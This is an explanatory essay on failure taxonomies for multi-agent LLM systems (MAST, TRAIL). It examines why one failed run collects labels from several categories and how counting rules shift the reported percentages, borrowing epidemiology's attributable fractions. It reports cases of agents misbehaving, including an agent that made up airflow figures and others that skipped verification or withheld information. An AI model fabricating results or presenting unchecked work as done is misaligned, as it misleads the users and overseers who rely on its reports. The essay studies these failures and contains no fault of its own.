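# Overlapping categories in taxonomies of multi-agent AI failures

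## Multi-agent systems, failed runs and the categories used to sort them

In current AI research, a multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents with separate roles that exchange messages to complete one task. Each agent consists of a language model, a prompt that sets its role, the conversation so far, and some means of acting, such as running code or calling a web service. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent similarly.

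A run is one attempt by a multi-agent system at one task. It leaves a trace of recorded messages, actions and tool results that a person or another model can read afterwards. A run fails when the system does not meet the task's objective. Cemri and colleagues measured six popular systems, built on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. They used different benchmarks for different systems, so the rates cannot be used to rank the systems.

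Researchers who want to know why runs fail read the traces and sort what went wrong into categories. A list of such categories is called a failure taxonomy. The one from Cemri and colleagues has three headings, which amount to poor specification, misunderstanding between agents and missed verification. A failed run often belongs under all three, so the percentage a paper publishes for each category depends on how its authors handled such runs.

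### A simulated software company

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a multi-agent system modeled on a software company, with agents acting as requirements analysts, programmers, reviewers and test engineers. A user submits a short request, such as one for a Gomoku game (five in a row on a grid), and the agents design, code and test the program. The coding phase has two steps, writing the program and completing it. The testing phase also has two, reviewing the code as text and trying out the running program.

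Exactly two agents talk at each of these steps. The instructor gives directions, and the assistant replies with a design decision or a piece of code. They go back and forth until they agree or reach a limit on the number of messages. Only the agreed result goes on to the next phase, so a programmer agent sees what the design phase decided but not the discussion behind it. This keeps the programmer's prompt short, but it loses any detail that the agents discussed and did not write into the result.

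Qian and colleagues name role flipping, repeated instructions and fake replies as known hazards of letting two agents talk unsupervised, and they wrote the opening prompts to prevent them. They also added a step in which the assistant asks the instructor for any missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. Both precautions address failures listed in the later taxonomy.

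Whether a run counts as failed depends on the test used, even before anyone asks why it failed. Of the programs ChatDev produced, 88% compiled and ran, but only 56% were free of placeholder code, meaning gaps left to fill in later.

### The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy

MAST, the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, sorts 14 specific kinds of fault, called failure modes, into three categories.

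| Category | Failure mode | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a constraint or requirement of the task |
| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role, for instance by acting as another agent |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes a step that is already complete |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out and the system reverts to an earlier state |
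| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when they should stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and loses its progress |
| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent faces unclear or incomplete information and does not ask |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that others need and does not pass it on |
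| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its stated reasoning |
| Verification | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objective |
| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or somebody checks only part of it |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but does not properly validate the result |

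The first category is called "Specification Issues" in the second version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, from April 2025, and "System Design Issues" in the third version and the text that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The newer name fits the modes better, since a lost conversation history is seldom the fault of whoever wrote the task description. Both names are in use, so a reader who compares percentages across papers has to know that they cover the same five modes.

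The category boundaries also changed. A workshop paper by the same group, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?* (Pan, Cemri and colleagues, 2025), reported 18 modes in four categories, after four expert annotators had studied runs of five systems on more than 150 tasks. One of those categories, "organizational breakdowns", is not in MAST. For the fuller paper, the group read about 150 traces closely. Three annotators then tested the definitions by labelling a small shared set of traces, and the group revised the taxonomy over several rounds, cutting the list from 18 modes to 17 and then to 14. By the end, the annotators agreed with a Cohen's κ of 0.88.

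That statistic needs a word of explanation. Two people who mostly answer "no" will agree often by luck alone, and κ corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

People could not read thousands of traces, so the group had a language model label 1,642 runs from seven systems. When they compared such a model with human experts, it matched them on 94% of answers, with a κ of 0.77. If both figures come from the same answers, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, which makes the 94% less impressive, though a κ of 0.77 is still respectable. That κ is lower than the agreement among the human annotators, and most published MAST percentages come from the large dataset, which relies on the model's labels.

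For each run, the model gives 14 independent yes/no answers, one per mode, so a run with five kinds of fault can get five "yes" answers. Of the $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible sets of answers, only 14 contain exactly one "yes". The answers don't record which fault came first, which agent committed it, or which one caused the run to fail.

In the released MAST data, one ChatDev run on a programming task is marked as showing at least nine failure modes: three from specification, five of the six from inter-agent misalignment, and premature termination from verification. Another run from the same batch is marked for disobeying the task specification and for reasoning-action mismatch, so it also falls into more than one category. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 newer runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer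 infrastructure. Even with the strongest of three models, Gemini 3 Flash, failed runs showed 2.6 distinct modes on average, compared with 5.3 for the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B.

### A failed login

Cemri and colleagues document a case that shows how the ticks accumulate. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, a supervisor agent delegates work to agents that each handle one app. The supervisor needs to log in to an account. The phone agent has access to the required username format but does not pass it on, and the supervisor does not ask for it. The login fails, as do several further attempts.

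Two modes apply without much argument: information withholding (2.4) for the phone agent and failure to ask for clarification (2.2) for the supervisor. Whether others apply depends on how an annotator reads the trace. Sending the same credentials each time looks like step repetition (1.3), but trying a new guess each time probably does not. If the supervisor kept trying after it was clear that the attempts could not work, that would suggest it was unaware of termination conditions (1.5). If it gave up while the phone agent could still have answered, the opposite label, premature termination (3.1), would apply. A strict annotator might add incomplete verification (3.2), since neither agent checked the username against the app's requirements before sending it. If the phone agent relayed an error message that hinted at the right format, ignored input (2.5) could also apply.

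So a run with one missing fact can plausibly receive labels from all three categories. Oddly, there is no separate mode for a prompt that leaves out a needed instruction, which an engineer might suspect first. Suppose the phone agent's prompt never told it to report format requirements. That is poor specification in the ordinary sense, but modes 1.1 and 1.2 cover only disobeying an instruction, and the agent was never given one.

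### Three kinds of overlap

"The categories overlap" can mean three things, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest reason for a run to get several labels is that it contains several different faults. A ChatDev programmer might leave out a feature the user asked for, and a tester might later approve the program without running it. Fixing the tester would not stop the programmer from omitting the feature, so both labels are accurate and dropping one loses information. Some of the high counts in Sebin and colleagues probably arise this way, although they also describe chains, in which a small mismatch between reasoning and action leads to a departure from the task and then to complete derailment. Whether a chain is three faults or one fault with consequences is a matter of judgement.

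A single event can also get more than one label because it has more than one aspect. Cemri and colleagues give the example of a Navigator, the agent that searches the code base in a software-repair system, which finds a solution and does not share it. Their examples label this behaviour in three different ways. Each label describes a real aspect of the event, so the differences need not be mistakes. But the system did only one thing wrong, and one fix would remove all the labels.

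The login case falls between these two. Counted by agent, there were two omissions, one by the phone agent and one by the supervisor, but only one message was missing, about the username format, and either agent could have brought it about. If either had acted differently, both labels might have been unnecessary. An annotator cannot settle whether there was one fault or two by reading the trace more carefully, because the answer depends on how one defines a fault.

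Finally, categories may overlap because of how they are defined. The clearest example comes from TRAIL, another taxonomy of errors in agent traces. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points out that TRAIL's "Goal Deviation", a planning and coordination error, and "Instruction Non-compliance", a reasoning error, both describe a system that did not do the task it was meant to do. In one trace, the model skipped a search tool that the plan called for and answered from its own knowledge. The annotation for that step contains both labels, with identical evidence for each. The second label adds no information, and rewriting the taxonomy would remove it without any change to the system.

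Some of MAST's failure modes may have the same problem. Loss of conversation history (1.4) and conversation reset (2.1) both describe a system that falls back to an earlier point and loses what came after, but the first counts toward specification and the second toward inter-agent misalignment. Incomplete and incorrect verification (3.2 and 3.3) are also hard to tell apart when a check took place but was too shallow, though both belong to the same category, so confusing them does not change the category totals. High agreement among annotators does not rule out overlap, because annotators who consistently tick both boxes for the same behaviour agree perfectly.

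Two ticks on a sheet of yes/no answers about a failed run may stand for two faults, one event with two aspects, or one behaviour with two names. Someone who has only the sheet cannot tell which.

This matters when someone turns the sheets into percentages. Suppose the failed login has four labels: information withholding, failure to ask for clarification, step repetition and incomplete verification. Label share is a category's labels divided by all labels. Inter-agent misalignment has two of the four labels, so it gets 50% of this run, and specification and verification get 25% each. Run prevalence is the fraction of runs with at least one label from a category. By that measure, the run counts fully toward all three categories, and over many such runs the percentages add up to far more than 100%. An annotator can also pick the most important category as the primary one, in which case the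 other two get nothing.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that learn when to consult a stronger model, assigns each failed run all the MAST labels that apply and one primary failure mode. Exact agreement on the primary mode was 87.5%, so the choice differed for one run in eight even with the whole list of labels available. According to the study, several inter-agent modes can only occur where agents communicate, so a low percentage for that category may reflect how little the agents communicated.

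Cemri and colleagues publish a percentage for every failure mode and category, and others have quoted such figures to explain why multi-agent systems fail. For a run like the failed login, the same trace and labels will support quite different figures. Should a published percentage of failures count labels, events, runs or causes?

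## Why one failed run earns labels from several categories

A failed run usually has several causes, and each of them can account for the whole failure. This makes causes difficult to count, although counting them seems like the most useful of these options because anyone repairing a system needs to know what to repair. The problem is clearer in an invented run than in a real trace, because the writer can stipulate what would have happened if things had gone differently.

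### A constructed run: the sales report

In a hypothetical run, a user asks a team of three agents for March sales by region, net of refunds. A planner reads the request and delegates the work, an analyst queries the sales table, and a reviewer, which can also see the request, approves the report or sends it back.

The planner asks the analyst to total March sales by region but doesn't mention subtracting refunds. The analyst finds a column headed "adj" next to the sale amounts. The column could contain refunds, discounts or tax corrections, but the analyst doesn't ask which. It adds up the sale amounts and reports $300,000 for the North and $200,000 for the South, $500,000 in all. The reviewer checks that the two regions add up to the total and approves the report. But the column contained refunds, $25,000 in the North and $15,000 in the South, so the total should have been $460,000 and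 the run fails.

Under MAST, the planner disobeyed the task specification (1.1), the analyst failed to ask for clarification (2.2), and the reviewer's verification was incomplete (3.2). The run therefore gets one label from each category, and each label clearly fits its definition.

Now suppose that one of the three agents had done its job and the other two had behaved as before.

| The one correction | What happens next | Labels the trace still earns |
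|---|---|---|
| The planner passes on "net of refunds" | The analyst looks for refunds, sees that only "adj" could contain them, and subtracts that column | 3.2 |
| The analyst asks what to do about "adj" | The planner goes back to the brief and replies that refunds must come off | 1.1, 3.2 |
| The reviewer compares the report with the brief | The reviewer sends the report back, and the analyst subtracts the refunds | 1.1, 2.2 |

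In every row the user gets the right figure. If $P$, $A$ and $R$ stand for the mistakes of the planner, the analyst and the reviewer, then

$$\text{failure} = P \wedge A \wedge R,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Each mistake was necessary, given the other two, and only the three together were sufficient. Someone who has to name a single cause can still do so, for instance by always choosing the earliest error, which here is the planner's, but the logic of the run gives the planner no larger part in the failure than the others.

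### Sufficient and component causes

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with diseases. Kenneth Rothman proposed a model for it in 1976. His definition of a cause, quoted in *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, allows it to act "alone or in conjunction with other causes". *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005), a later account of the model, defines a cause of a particular case of disease as an event, condition or characteristic without which the case would not have occurred when it did, if everything else had stayed the same. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of such conditions that inevitably produces the disease. "Minimal" means that if any member were missing, that set would not produce the disease. Each member is a component cause, and epidemiologists often draw the set as a pie with one slice per component.

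Their everyday example is a light switch. People think of the switch as the cause of the light because it is usually the last thing to change, but the light also needs power, intact wiring and a working bulb. In the sales report, the reviewer's approval is likewise the easiest step to blame because it comes last.

Component causes need not act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance. Years later, the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are both components of one sufficient cause of the fracture. The planner's omission is likewise a component cause, though it occurs several messages before any agent produces a wrong number.

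A disease can also have several sufficient causes, and so can a wrong sales total. The total might be wrong because nobody noticed a duplicated row in the table, even if neither the planner nor the analyst made a mistake. So the planner's omission was necessary for this failure, but not for failures in general. The philosopher Mackie (1965), writing about the causes of single events, called such a factor an *inus* condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. His example is a short-circuit that sets a house on fire but could not have done so without other conditions, such as flammable material nearby.

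### Fractions that sum to more than 100%

The sufficient-cause model explains why a given failure happened. *Unraveling Causality* points out that "what if?" is a different question. Developers ask it when choosing a repair, for example when they want to know how many failures would disappear if the planner stopped dropping requirements.

The epidemiological measure for this is the attributable fraction. For a disease $D$ and an exposure $E$, such as smoking, Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, writes it as

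$$\mathrm{AF} = \frac{P(D) - P(D \mid \bar{E})}{P(D)},$$

where $P(D)$ is the risk in the whole population and $P(D \mid \bar{E})$ is the risk among people without the exposure. If the exposure really causes the extra risk, the fraction is the share of cases that would not occur if everybody's risk fell to that of the unexposed.

Rothman and Greenland give an example with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. Without smoking, the rate in the last group would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. Without alcohol, it would fall to 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares sum to 142%.

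Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Removing both habits would lower the rate from 12 to 1 and prevent 11 cases in 12, or 92%. If neither habit ever protects anyone, at least $9 + 8 - 11 = 6$ of the 12 cases depended on both, and each of those cases counts toward both percentages. (A similar subtraction, applied to run prevalences, can give a minimum for the share of runs with labels from all three MAST categories.)

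Greenland and Robins (1988) give the classic statement of the result in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, using lung cancer in people exposed to both asbestos and smoking. Some of these people developed the disease only because they had both exposures, so they count in both the fraction of cases attributed to asbestos and the fraction attributed to smoking. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, quotes Greenland and Robins's conclusion that the fractions "can (and in fact do) sum to more than one". Rothman and Greenland note that the sum has no upper limit because a case can have any number of component causes.

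If 100 runs all failed exactly as the sales report did, correcting the planner alone would prevent 100% of the failures, as would correcting only the analyst or only the reviewer. These shares add up to 300%, but making all three corrections would still prevent only 100 failures.

Real systems fail in more than one way. Suppose that, of 100 failed runs, 50 needed all three mistakes, 30 needed only the planner's and the reviewer's, and 20 needed only the analyst's and the reviewer's. The preventable shares are then 80% for the planner, 70% for the analyst and 100% for the reviewer, which makes 250%. In general,

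$$\sum_k \mathrm{AF}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of failed runs, $\mathrm{AF}_k$ is the share of them that correcting fault $k$ alone would have prevented, and $m_i$ is the number of faults in run $i$ that had this property. The sum is the average number of single corrections that would each have saved a failed run.

This number can differ from the number of labels, and it can be zero. Suppose the analyst in the sales run had also counted the northern sales twice. Then neither passing on the refund requirement nor removing the duplicates would save the run on its own. A proper review would, since it could catch both errors. If the system had no reviewer, no single correction would save the run, and the run would add nothing to any fraction, however many labels it had.

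*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights", which assign a share to each class of sufficient cause, rather than to each individual cause, and sum to exactly 100%. For the mixed example, these would be 50%, 30% and 20%. The drawback is a longer list, with an entry for every combination of faults, most of which would be very rare. Totals above 100% meet some resistance in epidemiology too. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes the question as debated where all the fractions come from a single statistical model.

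A table that happens to sum to about 100% can mislead even informed readers. Krieger's main example is Richard Doll and Richard Peto's 1981 table of the causes of cancer, which attributed 30% to tobacco, 35% to diet and smaller shares to other factors, with best estimates summing to 97%. Doll and Peto had warned that a neat balance sheet was inappropriate when causes interact, but others widely quoted the shares as parts of one whole. In 1985, Peto published a revised version in which he gave the total as "200 or more" and noted that the earlier near-100 sum was a coincidence.

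Such shares can overlap, so the size of one doesn't limit the size of another. Rothman and Greenland describe an argument from the 1970s that missed this. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had suggested that occupational exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. The estimate may well have been too high, but the critics' sum didn't show that. It is the same mistake to reason that because better task descriptions would prevent 60% of a system's failures, better verification can prevent at most 40%.

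The cause that stands out also depends on what varies. In another of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a certain strain of fowl develops yellow shanks if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain develops it, while a farmer who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds white corn will attribute it to diet. Similarly, a developer who tries two reviewers with the same careless planner may conclude that verification is the problem, while one who tries two planners with the same careless reviewer may blame specification.

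Levine also objects that, even when the causal claim is right, an attributable fraction assumes an exposure can disappear while nothing else changes, which seldom happens in real interventions. Removing obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from removing it through liposuction. In the sales system, a prompt that tells the analyst to ask about anything unclear might lead it to ask about every column until the conversation reaches its message limit. Even given the right instruction, a real analyst may make some new mistake. The 100% for each correction is therefore an upper limit, and an actual repair could fall well short of it.

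### Why a verification label seldom comes alone

A correct report stays correct even if the reviewer checks nothing, so MAST's incomplete verification (3.2) and incorrect verification (3.3) can contribute to a wrong result only when there is already an error to miss. That error often gets its own label.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 50 of 100 drafts contain an error, and that the reviewer checks only the totals in 80 runs, regardless of whether the draft is right. Then 40 runs fail, and all of them have both an earlier error and a missed check. Another 40 runs, two-thirds of the 60 successes, have the same missed check but succeed because there was no error to find. Real data show the same kind of pattern. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports that verification faults appear frequently even in successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, another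 simulated software company.

If a better planner cuts the number of faulty drafts from 50 to 10, only 8 runs fail, even though the reviewer misses the same share of faulty drafts as before. Rothman and Greenland point out that the strength of a component cause depends on how common the causes that act with it are. A high count of harmful verification failures may therefore reflect the agents that write the drafts as much as the one that checks them.

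Two of the traces that Cemri and colleagues annotated each received labels from two categories. In one, a math system correctly works out that a man spent $4,500 on goats and cows, but then calculates how much money he has left and gives $5,500 as its final answer. This run is labeled with task derailment (2.3) and incomplete verification (3.2). In the other, MetaGPT writes a chess program whose code lacks most of the movement rules, and its tests don't cover the restrictions on pieces other than pawns. That run gets a specification label (1.1) and a verification label (3.3). In both cases, a check against the original request should have exposed the earlier mistake.

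But the earlier error doesn't always have a label. One math problem lists eight quiz scores, mentions a forgotten ninth, gives a mean of 70 and asks for the missing score. The system counts ten quizzes instead of nine and answers 130. The correct answer is 60, but no agent catches the error, even though 130 is higher than every other score on the list. The run's only label is incomplete verification, because MAST has no mode for a plain counting mistake. Cemri and colleagues deliberately concentrated on faults that better system design could address, and they acknowledge that other failures come from limits of the models, such as hallucination. So a run with only a verification label may also contain an earlier fault that MAST has no label for.

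Verification is also a broad category, and Levine explains that widening the definition of an exposure generally raises its attributable fraction, as long as the newly included people are at higher risk than those still outside it. One could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being older than 15, but that wouldn't explain what causes it. Similarly, a perfect final check would catch nearly every wrong answer, so a broad enough definition of "missed verification" would account for nearly every failure. That doesn't make verification the most promising thing to fix, since a perfect check may be as hard to build as a system that gets the answer right.

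Premature termination (3.1) is an exception within the verification category, because a run can fail just by stopping too early, even if every step until then was correct.

### When one fault leads to another

In the sales report, correcting the planner removes two labels, the planner's and the analyst's. If the message had included "net of refunds", the "adj" column would have been clear and the analyst would have had nothing to ask about. Correcting the analyst removes only the analyst's label, because the planner would still have dropped the requirement. The reviewer's label remains either way, since the reviewer would still have checked only the totals.

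MAST's definitions make some of these chains likely. An agent that loses its conversation history (1.4) may redo work it no longer has a record of, which is step repetition (1.3). A conversation reset (2.1) may also lead to step repetition, although MAST puts the two in different categories. In one software-repair run that Cemri and colleagues annotated, the planner and another agent each produce the same long message twice, and the run is labeled with both repetition and reset. Both labels may be accurate, with the reset causing the repetition, in which case fixing the reset would remove both failures.

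Cemri and colleagues found low correlations between their three categories, from 0.17 to 0.32, and took this as evidence that the categories capture distinct aspects of failure with limited overlap. It is reasonable to conclude that the categories are distinct, but limited overlap doesn't follow if "overlap" means that the same run has labels from several categories. Correlation measures whether the presence of one category predicts another. If each category appeared in 80% of runs, independently of the others, every correlation would be zero, yet 51% of runs ($0.8^3$) would have labels from all three.

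Individual failure modes correlated more strongly, up to 0.63. Cemri and colleagues suggest that a model labelling the runs may confuse modes with similar symptoms. They may be right, but modes would also correlate with perfectly accurate labels if one failure caused another, or if two modes described the same failure.

Similar symptoms are a problem because they can have different causes. Cemri and colleagues give the example of missing information, which can come from withholding (2.4), ignored input (2.5) or lost context (1.4). In the sales report, the symptom is that the analyst calculates gross sales. The planner may never have mentioned refunds, the analyst may have disregarded the instruction about them, or a long table may have filled the analyst's context and pushed the instruction out before the calculation began. The user gets the same wrong report in each case.

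Each cause needs a different repair, though. The planner could forward the whole brief, the analyst's prompt could list the requirements it has to meet, or the system could preserve instructions when it shortens a conversation. To identify the cause, an annotator first has to check whether the planner's messages include the refund requirement. If they do, the annotator then has to check whether the requirement was still in the analyst's context during the calculation. A trace that records only the messages between agents can't settle that, and an annotator who is unsure may tick both 2.5 and 1.4. The run then has labels from two categories for one fault, and one of the labels is probably false.

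### One event with two labels

The double label from the TRAIL benchmark has a different cause. Its annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, about 5.7 per trace, using more than 20 categories. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil and colleagues compare two of TRAIL's definitions. "Goal Deviation" means that "the system deviated from the task or the subtask", and "Instruction Non-compliance" means that it "failed to perform the task provided and instead did something else".

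In the trace where the model skipped its search tool, that one omission received two labels: Goal Deviation, rated high impact because the model departed from the planned steps, and Instruction Non-compliance, rated medium because the model did not use the search tool as instructed. The Goal Deviation annotation also mentions a fabricated output, which arguably deserves its own label, but neither category describes fabrication.

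Madvil and colleagues treat the two definitions as equivalent, but Instruction Non-compliance is perhaps better described as a subset of Goal Deviation. A system that does something else instead of its task has always deviated from it, whereas a system that strays for a few steps and then returns has deviated but still done the task. Under either reading, an annotator who sees Instruction Non-compliance could always apply the Goal Deviation label too.

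The constructed run suggests a way to tell such cases from real co-occurrence, by checking whether some change to the run would remove one label and leave the other. The planner's and the reviewer's mistakes can each be removed without the other, so they are separate faults. Of the planner's and the analyst's mistakes, only one can be removed alone, which indicates a causal chain. In the TRAIL trace, calling the search tool would remove both labels, and it is hard to think of a change that would remove just one.

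Two labels can fail this test even if their definitions are sound. The planner's omission in the sales report could also count as information withholding (2.4), since the planner knew about the refunds and did not tell the analyst. No change to that message would remove one label and leave the other. In other runs, though, only one definition applies. An analyst that rounds figures against instructions breaks a task requirement without withholding anything, and the phone agent in the login case withheld a username format that was not part of the user's task. The two labels describe different aspects of the planner's omission, so merging them would lose a useful distinction. But merging Instruction Non-compliance and Goal Deviation, or having annotators use only the narrower label when it fits, would lose very little.

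Many labels in TRAIL stand for different faults. Madvil and colleagues discuss a run in which an agent had to find airflow figures for two items in a YouTube video. Human annotators identified four problems. The agent's searches found nothing relevant, it called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments, it kept trying without adapting to the errors, and it made up the figures 1325 and 1250. Well-formed calls might also have ended the repeated errors, so those two labels probably belong to one causal chain. The invented figures are a separate fault, because the agent could have reported that it had found nothing. That would have removed the hallucination label and left the other three in place, but the run would still have failed because the user would not have had the figures.

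## How the counting rule changes the reported percentages

The percentage reported for a failure category depends on what is counted and what that count is divided by. The same set of labels can give at least five different, arithmetically correct percentages for one category.

### Five counting rules

Suppose annotators have given each of $N$ failed runs at least one label. Let $n_{ik}$ be the number of labels from category $k$ in run $i$, and let $n_i$ be the total number of labels in that run.

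The label share from the failed login is, in symbols,

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_i n_{ik}}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

These shares always sum to 100%.

Run prevalence becomes

$$p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i [\,n_{ik} \ge 1\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A second label from the same category makes no difference to the result.

Labels per run has the same numerator as label share, but divides it by the number of runs:

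$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_{ik}.$$

The average number of labels per run in category $k$, written $\ell_k$, can exceed 1 because a run can have up to five specification labels in MAST, so it isn't a percentage. Summing $\ell_k$ over the categories gives $\ell$, the average number of labels of any kind per run, and the label share of category $k$ is $\ell_k/\ell$.

Root-cause share counts each run once:

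$$r_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i [\,c_i = k\,],$$

where $c_i$ is the one category that the annotator blames for run $i$. The formula is trivial, but $c_i$ does not appear on a sheet of yes/no answers. Somebody has to choose it.

Fractional counting also gives each run a total weight of 1, but splits that weight among the run's labels, much as some university rankings split the credit for a paper among its co-authors:

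$$f_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{n_{ik}}{n_i}.$$

For a single run, such as the failed login, fractional counting gives the same answer as label share. Over many runs they diverge, as one can see by rewriting label share as

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_i n_i \,(n_{ik}/n_i)}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

This is an average of the same per-run fractions, but a run with six labels has six times the weight of a run with one. That weighting makes sense if the six labels are six defects to fix, but if they all describe one mistake, it counts that mistake six times.

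### One hundred constructed runs

In a hypothetical set of 100 failed runs, 50 have a label from each of three categories, specification (S), misalignment (M) and verification (V). Another 30 have M and V, and 20 have only S. That makes 70 S labels, 80 M labels and 80 V labels, or 230 in all. To calculate root-cause shares, suppose the faults in each run occurred in the order S, M, V, as they did in the sales report. One annotator always blames the earliest fault and another always blames the last.

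| Counting rule | S | M | V | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label share | 30% | 35% | 35% | 100% |
| Run prevalence | 70% | 80% | 80% | 230% |
| Labels per run | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Root-cause share, earliest fault | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Root-cause share, last fault | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Fractional counting | 37% | 32% | 32% | 100% (before rounding) |

Verification accounts for 0% to 80% of failures, depending on the counting rule. Specification has the smallest label share but the largest fractional share, because the 20 runs labeled only as specification failures are a fifth of all runs but supply only 20 of the 230 labels.

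The two root-cause rules produce the most different percentages because a check comes after the work it checks. An annotator who blames the earliest fault will seldom blame the check, while one who blames the last fault usually will. Either annotator could be consistent and agree with every colleague trained on the same rule. Researchers have coded one set of 536 real failures under more than one rule, so the size of the effect can be measured.

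Label share also depends on how finely a taxonomy divides each category. Suppose each of the 70 runs with a specification fault had two S labels, such as step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions. There would then be 140 S labels out of 300, so the label shares would be 47% for specification and 27% for each of the other two categories. Specification would move from last place to first, but run prevalence wouldn't change, because specification would still occur in 70 runs and each of the other two categories in 80.

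If a developer rewrote the prompts for the original runs and every S label disappeared while the number of M and V labels stayed the same, misalignment and verification would each rise from 35% to 50% of all labels. A team that tracked only label shares might conclude that the new prompts had made communication and checking worse.

This problem also partly affects run prevalence. If the twenty S-only runs now succeed and the other 80 still fail, misalignment and verification both occur in all 80 failed runs, so their prevalence among failures rises from 80% to 100%. Only a count per 100 attempted runs stays at 80.

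Conversely, a system can improve without changing the percentages. If half the failed runs of each type had succeeded, the system would fail half as often, but every figure in the table would be the same. Readers therefore need the failure rate as well as the breakdown to track progress.

### MAST's headline percentages

Cemri and colleagues give 44.2% for specification, 32.3% for inter-agent misalignment and 23.5% for verification. The second version of their paper had 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. Both sets sum to 100%. If the figures were the percentage of runs with each category of failure, they would sum to 100% only if runs averaged exactly one category each.

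The figures for the individual modes also suggest that the percentages are label shares. The five specification modes have 11.8%, 1.5%, 15.7%, 2.8% and 12.4%, which add up to exactly 44.2%, and the modes in the other two categories add up to their category totals too. Prevalences wouldn't add up this way, since a run with both step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions counts under both modes but only once under the category. Root-cause shares would, but the labelling model gave 14 independent answers per run and did not choose among them. Another table in the paper gives labels per run, and some of its entries exceed 1, so they can't be fractions of runs.

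For a single failure mode, which a run either has or lacks, there is a simple conversion:

$$p = s \times \ell.$$

Step repetition accounts for 15.7% of all labels. If runs average 1.2 labels each, it occurs in 19% of runs, and if they average 2.9, it occurs in 46%. Readers need the average number of labels per run to convert the published percentage into the share of runs affected.

Those two averages are realistic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a public version of the labels for 1,242 runs, lists the average of each system's yes/no answers, with 1 for a failure mode that is present. Multiplied by 14, the averages come to about 2.9 labels per run for AG2, a framework for conversations between agents, when it uses Claude, and about 1.2 for AppWorld, OpenManus and HyperAgent. The last three averages are identical to four decimal places, which is a little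 odd, so it's best to treat the figures as approximate. In a pool with equal numbers of runs from each system, AG2 runs would have more than twice the influence of AppWorld runs on the label shares.

The legend on the Stanford page, apparently a template for ordinary benchmarks, gives 1 as "correct". If that were right, AppWorld would have about 13 of the 14 failure modes per run, far more than anyone has reported for it. The 1 must mean that a failure mode is present, so AG2 with Claude ranks first because it has the most failure labels.

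The reported percentages also depend on the number of modes in each category. MAST has five specification modes, six misalignment modes and three verification modes. If all 14 were equally common, the categories would have 36%, 43% and 21% of the labels. The published shares are higher than this for specification, lower for misalignment and slightly higher for verification. Misalignment has a larger total share than verification, but its average mode has 5.4% of all labels, compared with 7.8% for the average verification mode. Some modes are much broader than others, so dividing by the number of modes isn't the right answer either, but it shows how much the ranking depends on how the taxonomy divides failures into modes.

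The boundary between specification and verification matters most. MAST files "unaware of termination conditions" (1.5) under specification and "premature termination" (3.1) under verification, although both concern when to stop. Moving the first mode to verification would give verification 35.9% of the labels, misalignment 32.3% and specification 31.8%. That would reverse the order of the three categories without changing any labels. This is easy to check with label shares because they can be added, but recalculating prevalences would require the original annotation sheets.

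Reasoning-action mismatch accounts for 13.2 of the 32.3 percentage points in "inter-agent misalignment", even though an agent can act against its own stated reasoning with no other agent in the system. Information withholding, which does need a second agent, accounts for only 0.8.

Misalignment's share fell by 4.6 points between the two versions of the paper, but misalignment may not have become rarer, because its share also falls when annotators find more failures of other kinds. For the same reason, the change doesn't show that specification failures became more common.

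### Eight labels per run

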